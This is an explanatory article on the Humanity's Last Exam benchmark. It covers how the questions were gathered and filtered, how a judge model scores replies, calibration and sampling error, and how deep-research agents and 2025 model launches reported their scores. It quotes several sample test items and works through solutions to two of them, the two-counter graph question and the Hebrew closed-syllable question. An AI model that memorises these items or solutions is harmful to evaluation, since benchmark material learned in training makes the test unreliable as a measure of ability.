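# Humanity's Last Exam: how a hard benchmark became a standard figure in AI model launches

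## What the exam asks and how it is scored

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions for testing AI models. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, and Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, released it in January 2025 and finalized the current public version that April. AI companies soon began quoting HLE scores when launching new models. Each score is a single percentage, and interpreting it requires some knowledge of the questions and how the builders score a model's replies.

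HLE is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers that researchers use to compare AI models. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. An older one, Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from nutrition to international law. It was hard for the models of the day when Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released it in 2020. By 2024 the leading models got more than 90% of it right, and their scores were too close together to show which model was better. This problem is called saturation, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark results, describes as leading models quickly reaching near-perfect scores. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives saturation as the reason for building a much harder test. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, co-wrote that paper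 too.

### The questions

HLE covers more than a hundred subjects, but mathematics makes up 41% of the questions and therefore 41% of the possible score. Biology and medicine account for 11%, computer science and AI for 10%, chemistry for 7% and engineering for 4%. Physics, the humanities and social sciences, and a mixed remainder make up 9% each. These percentages come from the peer-reviewed version of the exam paper, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium published in *Nature* in 2026 under the title *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

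About 14% of the questions include an image that the model has to interpret. The other 2,158 form the text-only subset, which testers use to score models that cannot take images. Multiple-choice questions, with at least five options each, make up 24% of the exam, and the rest call for a short exact answer such as a number or a name. The builders barred open-ended questions, matters of interpretation and anything about weapons of mass destruction. They wanted questions that a quick web search could not settle, and they sent a question to human reviewers only if leading models of 2024 had failed it.

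One published sample question, from ecology, concerns a small oval bone that hummingbirds have on each side of the tail, and asks how many paired tendons it supports. The bone is a sesamoid, which means that it lies inside a tendon, as the human kneecap does. The question places it in the "caudolateral portion" (toward the rear and side) of the aponeurosis where the muscle *depressor caudae* inserts. An aponeurosis is a flat sheet of tendon, and the *depressor caudae* pulls the tail down. A solver can look up these terms, but the count is harder because nobody can deduce it from the wording. It takes a dissection, or a memory of someone else's description of one. Phan and colleagues print the question without its answer, but the answer is a whole number, probably a small one, so a lucky guess would be marked correct.

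A computer science sample needs no rare facts at all. Picture a network of points and lines, with two counters on neighboring points. At each step, chance picks one counter and moves it to a random neighbor of the point where the other counter stands. The question is which class of networks guarantees that, in the long run, every possible placement of the two counters becomes equally likely, wherever they started. There are five options, among them all connected networks, all connected bipartite ones and all connected non-bipartite ones. (A network is bipartite if two colors suffice to paint its points so that every line joins different colors.)

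A solver can work out the answer to this question by reasoning. If a network is in separate pieces, the counters never leave the piece where they began. If it is bipartite, each counter stays on its first color because it always lands next to the other counter. In either case, the counters cannot reach some placements. The right class therefore contains only connected networks that are not bipartite, and only one of the five options fits.

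The other samples are as varied. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, cite translating Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone and identifying closed syllables in Biblical Hebrew. The exam thus mixes recall of very obscure facts with long chains of deduction, and the total score doesn't show which a model is better at.

### From a reply to a score

The tester sends each question to the model with a fixed instruction to give an explanation, an answer, and a confidence between 0% and 100% in separate fields. For the builders' live leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the testers also set the model's "temperature" to zero where possible, which removes most of the randomness from its choice of words.

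A second AI model then marks the replies. The builders use the January 31, 2025 version of o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. This judge receives the question, the reply and the correct answer. It returns the reply's final answer, a short comparison with the correct one, a verdict of yes or no, and the tested model's confidence. Simply comparing characters would fail because a reply may give a decimal where the key has a fraction, and some matches take several steps of reasoning to confirm. The instructions allow a small margin on numerical problems, so the judge should return a yes if the key has 1/3 and the reply ends in 0.333. It returns a no if there is any ambiguity or inconsistency.

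The builders also forbid the judge from solving the problem or arguing for any answer other than the key's. An answer therefore counts as correct on HLE if it agrees with the key, so a right answer is marked wrong when the key contains an error.

Accuracy is the number of yes verdicts divided by the number of questions. For example, 1,153 out of 2,500 is 46.12%. There is no partial credit, and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out that "I don't know" earns nothing either, so a model loses no accuracy by guessing. If the 600 or so multiple-choice questions had five options each, blind guessing would get about 120 of them right on average, or 4.8% of the whole exam. Some have more than five options, which lowers the figure a little. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the exam builders' own paper, cautions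 that small movements near zero are weak evidence of progress.

The scores described so far are no-tools scores, for which the model uses only its own knowledge and reasoning. For a with-tools score, the model may also search the web, run code or both, and accuracy is calculated the same way. Tools can make questions easier. A search might find the anatomical paper behind the hummingbird question, and a short program could try the two counters on a few small networks and rule out most of the options. Before fixing the public set in April 2025, the exam's builders flagged questions that a model got right with search and wrong without it, checked each by hand, and removed those that a web search easily answered.

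Even a no-tools score depends on how much a model writes before it answers. Across six reasoning models, the exam's builders found that accuracy rose with output length up to about 16,000 tokens (fragments of words) and fell beyond that. The fall may partly reflect the difficulty of the questions, since a model is likely to write the most when it is stuck. The choice of judge also matters a little. Scale Labs notes that a different judge model or prompt could change verdicts on edge cases, such as how precise a number has to be, and encourages testers to document both.

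### Calibration error

The confidence field feeds a second metric. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *PixMix*, a paper on training image classifiers from which the exam takes its formula, give the example of a weather forecast: if it puts the chance of rain at 70% on ten occasions, rain should fall on seven of them. Calibration error measures the distance from that ideal. In practice the tester sorts the answers by confidence, divides them into groups, and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers there:

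$$\text{RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(a_b - c_b)^2}$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, $a_b$ is the accuracy in the group, and $c_b$ is its average confidence. RMS stands for root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared gap between accuracy and confidence.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 50, it gives a confidence of 90% but gets only 10 right, which is 20% accuracy and a gap of 70 points. On the other 50, it gives a confidence of 40% and gets 5 right, which is 10% accuracy and a gap of 30 points. The squares of the gaps are 4,900 and 900, their average is 2,900, and the square root of that is about 54. A plain average of the gaps would be 50. Squaring gives the larger gap more weight, so highly confident errors raise the result most. If a reply states no confidence, the judge records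 100%.

A low calibration error is easy to misread. If the same model had given a confidence of 15% for all 100 answers, its error would be close to zero because it got 15 right, but its confidence would not help identify which 15. Han, Lee and colleagues at Scale AI describe a real case of this kind in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?* (2025). OpenAI's o3 had a much lower calibration error on HLE than earlier models, and the researchers wanted to know whether it had become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. As a baseline, they kept each model's answers but replaced its confidences with random numbers from 0 to 100.

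| Model | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) | Calibration error | Error with random confidences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 20.3 | 55 | 34 | 36 |
| o4-mini (high) | 18.1 | 77 | 57 | 39 |
| o3-mini (high, text only) | 13.4 | 96 | 80 | 42 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 8.0 | 93 | 83 | 45 |

The three other models did far worse than random numbers, because they nearly always gave high confidence scores and were mostly wrong. o3 did about as well as random numbers. Its confidence scores were spread almost evenly over the whole range, and Han and colleagues saw no strong relation when they plotted them against accuracy. On a set of simple arithmetic problems, where o3 got 96.7% right, it was underconfident, with an average confidence of 84% and a calibration error of 24. Asking o3 to explain its confidence score reduced that error to 9 and left accuracy almost unchanged, so the wording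 of the prompt affects this metric considerably.

Sources disagree somewhat on how much calibration error reveals about hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. Scale Labs treats the pattern at the exam's release, calibration errors above 80 with accuracy below 10%, as strong evidence of hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes the connection as only loose, because the metric measures how badly a model estimates its own accuracy after answering. The o3 result supports the more cautious reading, since a model can cut its error by more than half and still assign confidence to its answers more or less at random.

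The leaderboard ranks models by accuracy and also lists their calibration error, which can differ widely between models with similar accuracy. Two entries with accuracies of 46.50% and 46.44% have calibration errors of 20 and 51.

### Sampling error

Another 2,500 questions of the same kind would have given each model a slightly different score. The usual approximation for a 95% interval, which Han and colleagues also use for their error bars, puts the margin on either side of a score at

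$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy and $n$ the number of questions. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 has 46.12% on the leaderboard. Multiply 0.4612 by 0.5388, divide by 2,500, take the root, multiply by 1.96, and the result is 0.0195, or 1.95 points. The interval runs from 44.17% to 48.07%.

Scale Labs accounts for these margins in its ranking. It counts one model as better than another only if the bottom of the first model's interval is above the top of the second's. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that are better than it under this rule. The leader, at 54.80%, is therefore alone in first place, and the five models scoring from 46.50% down to 44.32% share second. A launch announcement that placed the first of those five ahead of the fifth would rely on a 2.18-point difference that Scale Labs does not count as a lead.

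The rule is stricter than a standard test of the difference between two independent scores, requiring a gap of about 3.9 points near the middle of the scale rather than about 2.8. Because every model answers the same questions, a tester with the full results could also compare two models question by question and often detect an even smaller difference, but a reader who has only the published totals cannot do this. Scores for single subjects are much less certain. Engineering has only about 100 questions, so a score near 46% has a margin of almost ten points either way. All these margins account only for chance in which questions were selected. Mistakes in the answer key or the use of a different judge would add to the uncertainty.

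### What the builders say a high score would mean

Scale Labs describes HLE as designed to be the last academic exam of its kind for AI, a narrower claim than the name suggests. According to its builders, high accuracy would demonstrate cutting-edge scientific knowledge and expert-level performance on closed questions, which have one answer that a marker can check. It would not by itself indicate that a model can do research on its own, or that it is artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Phan and colleagues made the same distinction in the original paper, and the *Nature* version adds that the exam leans toward mathematics, science and engineering.

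The writer of each HLE question already knew the answer and had narrowed the problem until the answer fitted on one line. A researcher has to find a question worth asking, decide what would count as an answer, and notice when the approach is failing, and HLE gives no marks for any of that. "Expert-level" refers to the specialist in each field. No single person is a specialist in a hundred fields, so a score of 50% or 60% does not correspond to any real person's mark. The builders hoped that pushing closed exams to their limit would speed up a move to benchmarks for more open-ended work.

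## Why it was built, and the first scores (September 2024 to January 2025)

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI announced the exam on September 16, 2024, a few days after OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. They gave contributors until November 1 to submit questions and published the finished set and the first scores in January 2025.

### The builders' reasons

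The Center for AI Safety's public call for contributions, *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, gives o1 as the immediate reason for building the exam. The model had scored near the maximum on all the most popular benchmarks, including MMLU, on which AI systems had done no better than chance a few years earlier. The organizers concluded that they could no longer track AI progress well or tell how far AI systems were from expert level.

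Scores from that period support them, at least for the tests they had in mind. Anthropic's Claude models rose from about 77% on MMLU in 2023 to nearly 89% a year later, according to a Reuters report in the Deccan Herald. A model at 89% can gain at most 11 points, however much it improves. Scores also rose on MATH, a set of competition problems that Hendrycks also helped create. In Scale AI's announcement of the first HLE results, he recalled that the best model scored below 10% in 2021, and that few people expected scores above 90% only three years later.

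Some other tests were still hard for models. o1 got only about 21% on one version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual pattern puzzles, and some researchers took such results as a sign that planning and abstract reasoning were better measures of intelligence. Hendrycks told Reuters that ARC's visual format made it less suitable for language models and that the new exam would also require abstract reasoning. Harder academic tests existed too, but they were narrower. Phan and colleagues cite GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and FrontierMath, which covers only mathematics. The builders wanted a test as hard as these and as broad as MMLU.

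Phan and colleagues also argue that a clear measure of progress gives scientists and policymakers a common reference point for discussing how AI is developing, what risks it brings and what rules it needs. A public test can only do this if its scores reflect ability and not memory. This was a second weakness of the older benchmarks, because their answers may have ended up in the data that developers use to train models. VUB, a Brussels university whose researchers contributed to HLE, notes that it is hard to be certain that a given test was not in a model's training data. Hendrycks therefore said from the start that some of the new questions would stay private.

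### The partners, the idea and the name

The Center for AI Safety studies how to reduce large-scale risks from AI, gives other researchers computing power and advocates for AI safety through a separate fund. Scale AI is a business that sells data and tools, and its potential customers include the developers whose models the exam ranks. Three of the exam paper's four joint first authors worked at the Center, and two of its three senior authors, including chief executive Alexandr Wang, worked at Scale AI. The third senior author, Hendrycks, was also an adviser to Scale AI (*When AI passes this test, look out*, The Star, 2025, reprinted from the New York Times). He also advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Critics later cited such ties as an objection to the exam.

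By Hendrycks's account, the idea came out of a conversation with Musk. He told the New York Times, as quoted in *OpenAI’s deep research can complete 26% of Humanity’s Last Exam* (McKenna, 2025), that Musk looked at the MMLU questions, called them "undergrad level" and said he wanted things "that a world-class expert could do". The call for questions applied much the same standard. Its organizers had found that questions by undergraduates tended to be too easy for the models, and their rule of thumb was that a question is probably too easy if a randomly selected undergraduate can understand what it is asking.

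According to TechRadar's *Could you pass 'Humanity’s Last Exam'?*, the builders originally named the project "Humanity's Last Stand" and later softened the name. The description of the exam also became more modest. The January 2025 paper presented it as the "final" closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind. The version published in *Nature* a year later, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, leaves the exam's name out of its title and replaces "final" in the abstract with "expert-level".

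### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

The organizers encouraged submissions from people with at least five years in a technical job or at least a doctoral student's academic training. Contributors had to write their own questions, with answers that other experts in the field would accept. Professors could reuse questions from old exams that the public could not access. The organizers banned trick questions, and their ban on weapons topics also covered cyberweapons and virology.

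Scale AI sponsored a $500,000 prize pool, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. The organizers also offered co-authorship of the paper to anyone with an accepted question, and people with more accepted questions would be listed higher. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees.

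Before a question could go to a human reviewer, several leading models tried to answer it. Scale AI's list includes GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google. A question with an exact answer passed this filter if the models could not solve it. A multiple-choice question passed if the models did worse on average than random guessing, or worse than one in five for a question with five options.

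The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts, which yielded about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong. Scale AI calls the 70,000 "trial questions", but the paper's term, "attempts", is probably more accurate, because contributors could change a question and try again. The organizers encouraged this when a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. The contributor might then add answer options, for instance, to make a lucky guess less likely.

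The human reviewers rejected at least some questions that exposed a weakness in the models but required no expertise. In Economist Writing Every Day's *Writing Humanity’s Last Exam* (2025), a contributor describes asking the models for hyperfactorials. The hyperfactorial of 4 is 1¹ × 2² × 3³ × 4⁴, or 27,648, and that of 5 is already 86,400,000. Every model failed on some fairly low numbers, but the reviewers rejected the question as too simple. They accepted another question, which he had submitted with an explanation of why he thought it was not too simple.

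All the reviewers had graduate degrees, and they chose submissions in their own fields. In the first round, one to three reviewers assessed each question against a standard rubric, and its author could improve it in response. In the second, organizers and reviewers picked the final questions from those rated good or outstanding. Because many solutions were highly specialized, the organizers did not expect reviewers to verify them fully if this would take more than five minutes. The reviews were therefore a better check on whether a question followed the rules than on whether its answer was right.

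The public set of January 2025 had 3,000 questions, less than a quarter of the number that had stumped the models. The builders kept other questions private to detect overfitting, which is when a model does better on the public questions than its ability warrants. They asked readers to report mistakes and, until March 21, offered rewards for finding major ones. As they removed faulty questions and those that a web search could easily answer, the public set shrank to 2,700 questions and then, in April, to the present 2,500.

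### What the difficulty filter does to a score

Phan and colleagues describe the low first scores as "partially by design", because the builders had tried to remove questions that models could already answer. Riemer and Peter also cite this filtering to explain why the first scores were so much lower than those on other benchmarks.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose people submit 10,000 questions, and a model has a 90% chance of answering each of the first 4,000 correctly, a 50% chance on each of the next 3,000, and no chance on the remaining 3,000. Like real models, it can answer the same question differently on each try. It would average 51% on the whole set. The builders then discard every question it answers correctly on a first try and test it again on the rest. In a stricter version, they keep only the questions it has failed twice.

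| Chance of a right answer | Questions submitted | Left after one failure | Right when retested | Left after two failures | Right when retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4,000 | 400 | 360 | 40 | 36 |
| 50% | 3,000 | 1,500 | 750 | 750 | 375 |
| 0% | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 4,900 | 1,110 | 3,790 | 411 |

The model has not changed, but its score falls from 51% to 22.7% after one round of filtering and to 10.8% after two. A third round would bring it down to 5.7%. If $p_i$ is the chance of a right answer to question $i$ on any one try, and the filter requires $k$ failures, the expected score on a large set is approximately

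$$\frac{\sum_i p_i\,(1-p_i)^k}{\sum_i (1-p_i)^k}$$

The denominator is the number of questions that pass the filter, and the numerator is the number of those that the model then answers correctly. The HLE filter used several models instead of repeated tries by one, but the effect is similar because questions that are easy for one model are often easy for the others.

The first scores were above zero because a model's answers are partly a matter of chance, so it can fail a question during filtering and get it right later. The builders could have repeated the filtering until these models got almost nothing right, but they decided to keep such questions as a natural part of the dataset.

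Multiple-choice questions passed the filter when the models did worse than random guessing, which favored questions with tempting wrong options. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the final public set. Random guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone would earn somewhat under 4.8%, which is probably still higher than GPT-4o's score.

This supports the paper's warning about small gains near zero. A new model could rise from under 3% to over 4% by choosing tempting wrong options less often than the models used in the filtering, even if it was no better at working out the right answers. A model that wasn't used in the filtering also has an advantage if it gets different questions wrong.

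Two models that came out after the November deadline, too late to help filter the questions submitted by then, also scored low in January. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 6.2%, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 9.4%. This suggests that the questions were hard for that generation of models in general, not only for the ones that had already failed them. The evidence isn't conclusive, since models of the same period tend to share weaknesses, but selection alone would not easily explain scores this low.

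### The first scores

The first scores were published in two versions. The January 2025 paper used all 3,000 questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. A later revision used the current 2,500 questions, with o3-mini as the judge, and its scores are the ones to compare with today's. In both versions, the models were tested without tools.

| Model | Accuracy, January 2025 (%) | Calibration error, January 2025 | Accuracy, revised (%) |
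|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.3 | 92.5 | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3 | 88.9 | 4.1 |
| o1 | 9.1 | 93.4 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text only) | 9.4 | 81.8 | 8.5 |

The January paper also tested xAI's Grok 2, which scored 3.8%, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 5.0%. The revision lowered the accuracy of all four models in the table. It changed both the questions and the judge, so it is impossible to tell from the totals how much each change contributed to the drop. The New York Times reported another score for o1, 8.3%.

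Summer Yue, then Scale AI's director of research, said that the models' few right answers could be the result of randomness. Chance may well account for some of the smaller differences, such as DeepSeek-R1's lead of 0.3 points over o1, which is well within the sampling error. R1 also answered only the text questions, because it cannot take images. But with 3,000 questions, the margin of error on o1's 9.1% is about one point either way, so its lead of 4.1 points over Gemini 1.5 Pro is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of questions. The three reasoning models had the three highest scores, even though the builders had used o1, among other models, to filter the questions. These scores support Scale AI's claim of a significant improvement over earlier models.

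Calibration errors ranged from 82 to 94 in January and from 73 to 89 after the revision. Phan and colleagues argue that models that get so few questions right should at least recognize their uncertainty. The difficulty filter probably raised these figures as well. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on each of 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, which makes it perfectly calibrated. If it gives the same answers every time, the filter removes those 900 questions and keeps the 100 it got wrong. On the remaining questions, its confidence is still 90%, its accuracy is zero and its calibration error is 90.

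Phan and colleagues report that the models of January 2025 frequently gave wrong answers with high confidence. Many of the questions are visibly specialized, so a well-calibrated model would have been less confident in its answers.

Models have since passed these scores, as Phan and colleagues expected. They noted that models had quickly gone from near zero to near perfect on earlier benchmarks, and thought it plausible that models would pass 50% on HLE by the end of 2025.

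## Research agents raise the scores (February to April 2025)

The builders released HLE on January 23, 2025. Ten days later, OpenAI reported a score of 26.6%, almost three times the best result in the builders' tests. On February 14, Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, reported 21.1%. Both scores came from deep-research agents, systems in which a model plans, searches the web, reads and calculates over many steps before it answers. The models in the builders' tests had no search or calculation tools, so the jump had at least two possible causes, the tools and a better underlying model.

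### Two launches in February

OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announces a ChatGPT feature that works on a request for 5 to 30 minutes and returns a report with citations. Most of the post covers practical uses, such as market research and comparing cars. HLE is the first benchmark in the post, appearing before GAIA, a set of real-world questions that are simple for people but hard for AI assistants.

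The HLE table in the post has nine rows. Six, from GPT-4o at 3.3% to DeepSeek-R1 at 9.4%, match the benchmark builders' January scores. Two more are for OpenAI's o3-mini, which scored 10.5% at medium effort and 13.0% at high effort. The last row is for the agent, which scored 26.6%. According to the footnotes, R1 and o3-mini answered only the text questions, and the agent could browse the web and run Python code. OpenAI credits the agent's score to the model behind the feature, a version of o3 optimized for browsing and data analysis. OpenAI had not yet released o3 itself.

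News reports often left out the footnotes. TechRadar's *OpenAI's Deep Research smashes records for the world's hardest AI exam* described a 183% improvement in less than two weeks, which is the rise from R1's 9.4% to the agent's 26.6%. *Agents Go Deep*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that R1 had worked without tools. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI recently joined the AI research assistant trend* called the comparison "somewhat unfair" for that reason, but added that the table gave a sense of how much tools could improve o3. The table could not show this because it had no score for o3 without tools.

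Perplexity's agent had a similar reception. Kowatek's *Perplexity launches its own freemium ‘deep research’ product* compared its score of 21.1% with 26.6% for OpenAI's agent and with the scores of three models without tools: Gemini Thinking (6.2%), Grok-2 (3.8%) and GPT-4o (3.3%). Perplexity's agent was much faster than OpenAI's, usually taking two to four minutes, according to Data Phoenix's *Perplexity has jumped into the research assistant trend*. People without a subscription could use it five times a day.

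Google had launched the first product called Deep Research on December 11, 2024, before HLE was released. Willison (2025), in *Introducing Perplexity Deep Research*, wrote that all three products did effectively the same thing. The two companies that launched theirs after the exam's release both reported HLE scores.

The scores also prompted Frank Downing, a research director at the investment firm ARK Invest, to forecast that models could saturate HLE within 12 months, McKenna reported. McKenna also reported Hendrycks's view that models would match people on this kind of test once they scored above 50%. OpenAI's next agent scored 41.6% that July, according to *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025).

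### How an agent answers a question

OpenAI trained its agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Training on difficult browsing and reasoning tasks taught the model to plan a series of steps, follow up on what it found, and backtrack when a step failed.

OpenAI published part of the agent's log for a GAIA question about conference proceedings that appeared in the journal *Scientific Reports* in 2012. The task was to name the nano-compound that is the subject of the one article that does not mention plasmons (waves of electrons in a metal). The agent soon found an article on "plasmonic crystals", which it could rule out. When it had trouble with a web page, it considered looking for a cached copy. It then worked out that the articles probably came from a European materials conference, and began looking for others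 from that conference. The published part contains nine searches and ten browsing steps. OpenAI hid the rest to keep the answer secret.

An agent could approach an HLE question in the same way. One sample question in Phan and colleagues' paper gives the Hebrew text of Psalm 104:7 and asks for all the closed syllables, those that end in a consonant sound. The answer must follow recent research on the Tiberian tradition, a medieval way of reading the Hebrew Bible aloud, and the question names four scholars in the field. In simplified spelling, the verse is *min ga'aratkha yenusun, min qol ra'amkha yehafezun* ("at your rebuke they flee, at the sound of your thunder they hurry away").

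The agent already has the verse but needs the rules for where syllables end. It would search for the four scholars, perhaps starting with Geoffrey Khan, and read their work on the shewa, two dots under a letter that mark either a very short vowel or no vowel.

The agent would then go through the verse word by word. Five closed syllables are easy to find: *min* (twice), *qol*, and the endings *-sun* and *-zun*. The shewa in *ra'amkha* is silent, so the *m* closes the syllable before it, which makes six. *Ga'aratkha* is harder because the shewa under the *t* follows a long vowel. Many textbooks treat a shewa there as a short vowel, so the *t* would begin a new syllable. In Khan's reconstruction it is generally silent, which makes *rat* a seventh closed syllable. The agent could check this against Khan's transcriptions of similar words before answering.

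A model that had learned only the textbook rule would miss the seventh syllable. A simple search might not help either, because there may be no page listing this verse's closed syllables. But scholars have published the rule needed to identify them, and the remaining step is to apply it.

The builders' rules barred questions answerable by simple lookup but accepted "non-trivial syntheses of published information". OpenAI describes its agent as a tool for finding, analyzing and synthesizing hundreds of online sources. The rules therefore admitted many questions of the kind that research agents are built for.

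Code helps with other questions. In the computer science sample about two counters on a network, a program could simulate the moves on small cases. On three points in a row, the counters reach only two of the four possible placements. Because this network is connected and bipartite, that result rules out two of the five options, "all connected graphs" and "all connected bipartite graphs". On a triangle with a fourth point attached to one corner, each of the eight placements would come up about 12.5% of the time, as the correct option predicts. A few such runs would catch a mistake in the model's reasoning, though they wouldn't prove the general result.

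Tools help much less with some other questions. Phan and colleagues included questions based on contributors' own experiments, to test knowledge that isn't easy to find online. If nobody has published the result, an agent can only look for related work and make an informed guess.

### How much of the gain came from tools

Models without tools were improving too. Phan and colleagues found that o3-mini at high effort scored 13.4% on the text-only subset of the final exam, compared with 7.8% for o1. The gain was concentrated in two subjects.

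| Subject (text-only questions) | o1 (%) | o3-mini, high effort (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.4 | 18.6 |
| Physics | 6.9 | 15.3 |
| Biology and medicine | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| Engineering | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| Computer science and AI | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Chemistry | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Humanities and social sciences | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| Other | 8.0 | 6.9 |

Only the differences in mathematics and physics are too large to put down to chance. A model can get far in these subjects by working through a problem, and o3-mini's small size probably limits how many obscure facts it stores.

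OpenAI's agent improved on o1 most in chemistry, in the humanities and social sciences, and in mathematics. o3-mini had not improved on o1 in the first two, so searching may have supplied facts that the smaller model lacked. However, the agent ran on a version of the full o3, which may have known more chemistry and history even without searching.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18.8% without tools, up from 6.2% in January for Google's earlier reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Kavukcuoglu (2025), the chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, reported the score in *Gemini 2.5*, the launch post of March 25, and called it the best among models "without tool use". The qualification made the claim fair, since both research agents had scored higher, Perplexity's by 2.3 points. Kavukcuoglu attributed the new model's performance to a much better base model as well as improved post-training, so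 reasoning training was not the only cause.

Running the same model with and without tools is a cleaner test. OpenAI did this for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, both released on April 16. AI News' *OpenAI Unveils o3 and o4-mini*, an article written with help from ChatGPT, lists the results.

| Model | Without tools (%) | With Python and browsing (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.32 | 24.90 | 4.58 |
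| o4-mini | 14.28 | 17.70 | 3.42 |

The o3 comparison is the more reliable of the two. Han and colleagues at Scale AI also measured o3 at 20.3% without tools, and the gain of 4.58 points is about twice what sampling error would explain. For o4-mini at high effort, they measured 18.1% without tools, which is higher than OpenAI's score for the same model with tools. The two no-tools scores for o4-mini therefore differ by more than the tools appeared to add. A difference in effort settings might explain this.

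The o3 results give a rough estimate of how much of the February jump came from a better model rather than from tools. OpenAI's agent scored 17.5 points more than o1. In April, o3 without tools scored about 11 points more than o1 had in January, nearly two-thirds of the agent's gain. This suggests that the better model contributed more to the jump than the tools did.

The estimate is approximate because the February agent used a different version of o3, with extra training for browsing, and the benchmark's builders changed the questions in between. OpenAI's checks may also have lowered the April scores for models using tools. *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025) describes counting an attempt as wrong if the model seemed to have found a page that gave away the answer.

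The effects of tools and training are also hard to separate, because OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when to use tools. An older model with the same browser would not necessarily gain 4.58 points, because it might search for the wrong thing or fail to combine what it found.

### The builders remove searchable questions

The builders finalized the exam on April 3, 2025, after checking by hand every question that a model got right only with search and removing those that were easy to look up. They replaced some of these from a backup pool, according to Scale Labs. The public set shrank by 200 questions, but that total includes questions removed because of errors, so it can't be used to work out how many were searchable.

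The manual check was necessary because a model can get a question wrong without search and right with it by chance. If a model had a 3% chance of answering each question correctly, with or without search, this would happen on about 79 of 2,700 questions (2,700 × 0.97 × 0.03). Without the check, the builders would have thrown out all of those questions needlessly.

For this procedure, the builders used search versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Perplexity's Sonar models. These tools searched quickly, whereas an agent might spend half an hour on a question, so questions that needed facts from several pages could easily stay in the benchmark. This fit the builders' rules, which had only ever excluded questions answerable by simple lookup. The revision made HLE a better test for agents in one respect, because a high score with tools now depended less on finding a page with the answer and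 more on combining information.

Removing searchable questions also made the exam a poorer measure of how much tools help, because the builders had removed questions that models got wrong without search and right with it. For example, a model that answered 540 of 2,700 questions correctly without tools and 675 with them would score 20% and 25%. If the builders then removed 100 of the 135 questions it got right only with tools, its scores on the remaining 2,600 would be 20.8% and 22.1%. The advantage from tools would fall from 5 points to 1.3, although neither the model nor its tools had changed.

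Phan and colleagues reported that current models scored about the same before and after the revision. Those models were tested without tools, and the score without tools hardly changes in the example either, so the similar scores are weak evidence that the revision made little difference to agents. OpenAI and Perplexity reported their February scores before the revision, so those scores are not strictly comparable with later ones. The 4.58 points that o3 gained from tools in April may also understate how much search helps with difficult academic questions in general.

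The revision also reflects the search tools of early 2025. Better agents can quickly find information that those tools missed, and because the exam is public, they may also find copies of its questions and answers.

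## A standard row in launch tables (May to December 2025)

In the second half of 2025, HLE scores became a regular part of model launches. xAI gave the exam its own heading when it announced Grok 4 in July, and Google made it the first row of its table for Gemini 3 Pro in November. OpenAI reported scores for ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, though not always prominently. Anthropic and two Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, published theirs in technical documents.

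### Where the companies put their scores

Most of the scores in the table below come from the developers' launch pages. The Grok 4 scores are from xAI's launch video, as reported in Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. The with-tools scores for GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro and the Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek models come from Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, which links each score to the developer's document.

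Zoom's list is useful for scores but unreliable for launch dates. It dates GPT-5 to December 2025, four months after its launch, and Claude Opus 4.5 to December 22, although Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.5 (Thinking)* (2025) gives the release date as November 24.

| Launch (2025) | Model | No tools (%) | With tools (%) | Where the score stood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 9 | Grok 4 | 25.4 | 38.6 | First benchmark, under its own heading |
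| July 9 | Grok 4 Heavy | – | 44.4 | First benchmark, under its own heading |
| July 17 | ChatGPT agent | – | 41.6 | First benchmark in the post |
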